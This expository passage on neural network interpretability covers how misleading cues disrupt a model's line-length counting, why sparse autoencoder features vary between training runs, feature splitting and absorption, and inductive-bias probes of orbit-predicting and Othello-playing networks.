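In records of changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" mark a point from which it can make sense to start counting. When the researchers inserted these symbols into ordinary prose, some of the attention heads that usually attend to the last line break attended partly to the symbols instead, and the model no longer predicted the next line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly pairs used in code.

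When a misleading cue makes the model's state wrong about the number of characters since the last line break, the state clearly misrepresents that number. The number is an objective fact about the text, and a typesetter would have reason to count the characters without knowing anything about the model. The state usually tracks the number, and the model uses the state to decide where to break the line, a decision the misleading cue also makes wrong. We don't need to widen the state's content to "characters since the last line break or @@", because the wider content wouldn't explain why the state helps the model break lines in prose.

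### Features that change from one run to the next

The line-position study used features to find the curve. Many researchers hope to go further and list all the concepts in a network this way, usually with a *sparse autoencoder*. This tool learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rewrites each internal state x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

For any state, most of the amounts a₁, a₂, a₃ are zero. Training adjusts the list to make the sum as close to x as possible. A researcher then reads the texts that activate a feature and tries to say what the feature represents.

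Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether two sparse autoencoders would learn the same features if only their random starting values differed. They trained both on the same activations of a small model, Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. They then paired each of the 32,768 features in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted two paired features as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, both for the directions that detect the features and for the directions that the features add to the reconstructed activation.

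By this standard, the two lists shared only 42 per cent of their features. A larger model, Llama 3 8B, with lists of about 131,000 features, had an overlap of 30 per cent. Even with nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35 per cent of the features in a list appeared in no other list. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, so a feature can be easy to interpret even if other autoencoders don't find it. The researchers conclude that a list of features is a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete inventory of what the model uses.

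The results depend heavily on the tool's settings. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement after longer training, and less when the list of features was longer or more features could be active at once. An older type of autoencoder also produced more stable features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a sharper effect. About 64 per cent of features were stable when 64 could be active at once and 56 per cent when 128 could, but almost none were when 256 could.

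Unstable features don't mean that there is nothing stable to find. Suppose that one run finds three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another finds these three instead:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

No feature in one list has a cosine above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so none match by the 0.7 standard, but the two lists span the same three-dimensional space. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds a similar pattern in practice, with separate runs recovering the same spaces even when their individual features differ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that broad groups of features with related meanings may be more consistent than the features themselves. The coarser description is therefore more likely than a list of individual features to capture a fact about the network.

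Longer lists also tend to split features, replacing a broad feature with several narrower ones. Sometimes this reveals finer concepts in the network, but splitting can also happen when there are none.

Suppose that a network's states are spread evenly along a short line from (1, −0.3) to (1, 0.3), and that only one feature can be active at a time. The average squared error is 0.03 with one feature, about 0.007 with two, and about 0.003 with three. Adding features always reduces the error, so the tool will keep splitting the line. Two features produce a border in the middle, while three produce two borders, neither in the middle, so the position of the borders depends on the number of features. If the states were instead bunched at the two ends, two features would reduce the error to zero. A third would not reduce the error further, and the border between the groups would stay where it was.

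Stable borders and new information about a named target are both signs of finer resolution. The line-position study has an example of each. The ranges of the counting features stayed much the same as the list of features grew, although an evenly spread curve might have been split endlessly. However, Gurnee and colleagues found three features that responded to the same range, about 20 to 45 characters. One was active at any page width, one mainly on wide pages, and one mainly near the end of the line. These features carry extra information about the page, so this split isn't just an artefact.

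Another artefact, called *absorption*, occurs when a broad feature fails to activate on a case that a narrower feature covers. A list may contain one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Because the tool is trained to use few features at once, the "lion" feature can also carry the information about the first letter, leaving the broader feature inactive. A researcher who took the broad feature for the network's own concept would wrongly infer that the network doesn't treat "lion" as starting with L. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their autoencoders, though they caution that the available test may not suit them, and they doubt that absorption is the main reason why runs differ.

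A feature can fail the repetition check because of the tool, even when the network's own states are stable. To find out whether a split is real, researchers need to change the narrower features separately. If changing "wide page" affects the model's predictions differently from changing "near the end of the line", the split is real, regardless of how many features the list contains.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

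A network can also pass every ordinary test of prediction even when its internal states don't match the structure its makers hoped for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

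The researchers then asked whether the network had learnt Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They trained the network further to predict forces, on the assumption that this would be easy if its states already reflected the law. For our own solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best described its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

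Part of this test may have been impossible for a network that sees only positions. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a heavy planet and a light one can follow the same orbit although the forces on them differ. No network could work out those forces from the orbits alone. This doesn't explain the whole failure, because a network with the right law could still have shown that the force falls with the square of the distance, and none of the five formulas shows this.

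Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general test, which they call an *inductive bias probe*. It trains a network briefly on many small, invented tasks and looks at how it generalises. If the network's states match the true states of the world, two things should hold:

- Inputs that lead to the same true state should get the same answer.
- Inputs that lead to different true states should often get different answers.

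One study tested networks that had learnt to predict Othello moves from game records. Their top choice was a legal move about 90 per cent of the time. But on new tasks, the main network scored only 0.70 for giving the same board the same answer and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had made the network more likely to lump different boards together.

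The networks tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed exactly the same next moves. A network trained to reconstruct the board often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. A simpler game shows why a network might group boards this way. A piece on a row of five squares can move left, move right or stay still, as long as it stays on the row. All three moves are legal from squares 2, 3 and 4, so a network doesn't need to distinguish these squares to name a legal next move.

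The class of boards with the same legal moves is coarse, objective and useful for the task that the network learnt. An Othello player could describe this class without knowing about the network. It passes the target check as a state about legal moves but fails as a state about the board, because it merges boards that differ in who is winning. Networks that separated boards better therefore also did better when the researchers trained them to identify which player had more pieces.

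The test measures how a network learns new tasks and doesn't examine its internal states directly. A network might encode the full position in its activations but not use it when learning something new. In the row of five squares, a network that predicted legal moves perfectly over a long game would have to distinguish squares 2, 3 and 4 somehow, or it couldn't tell when the piece had reached the end. The result therefore shows which distinctions the network uses to learn new tasks, which is a demanding form of the use check.

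*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, suggests that the failure with orbits came partly from the network's design. The original network divided each coordinate into about 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token, so before training, its representations of neighbouring positions were no more alike than those of positions at opposite ends of the solar system. The paper identifies three missing assumptions: that nearby positions are similar, that the representation of space is stable, and that the next position depends mainly on the last few.

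The last of these determined what kind of model the network learnt. Networks given only a short stretch of the orbit learnt a Newtonian model based on forces. Networks given a long stretch learnt a model based on the overall shape of the orbit, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. Planets' elliptical orbits are also an objective fact, and a network can track them accurately without representing the force that produces them.
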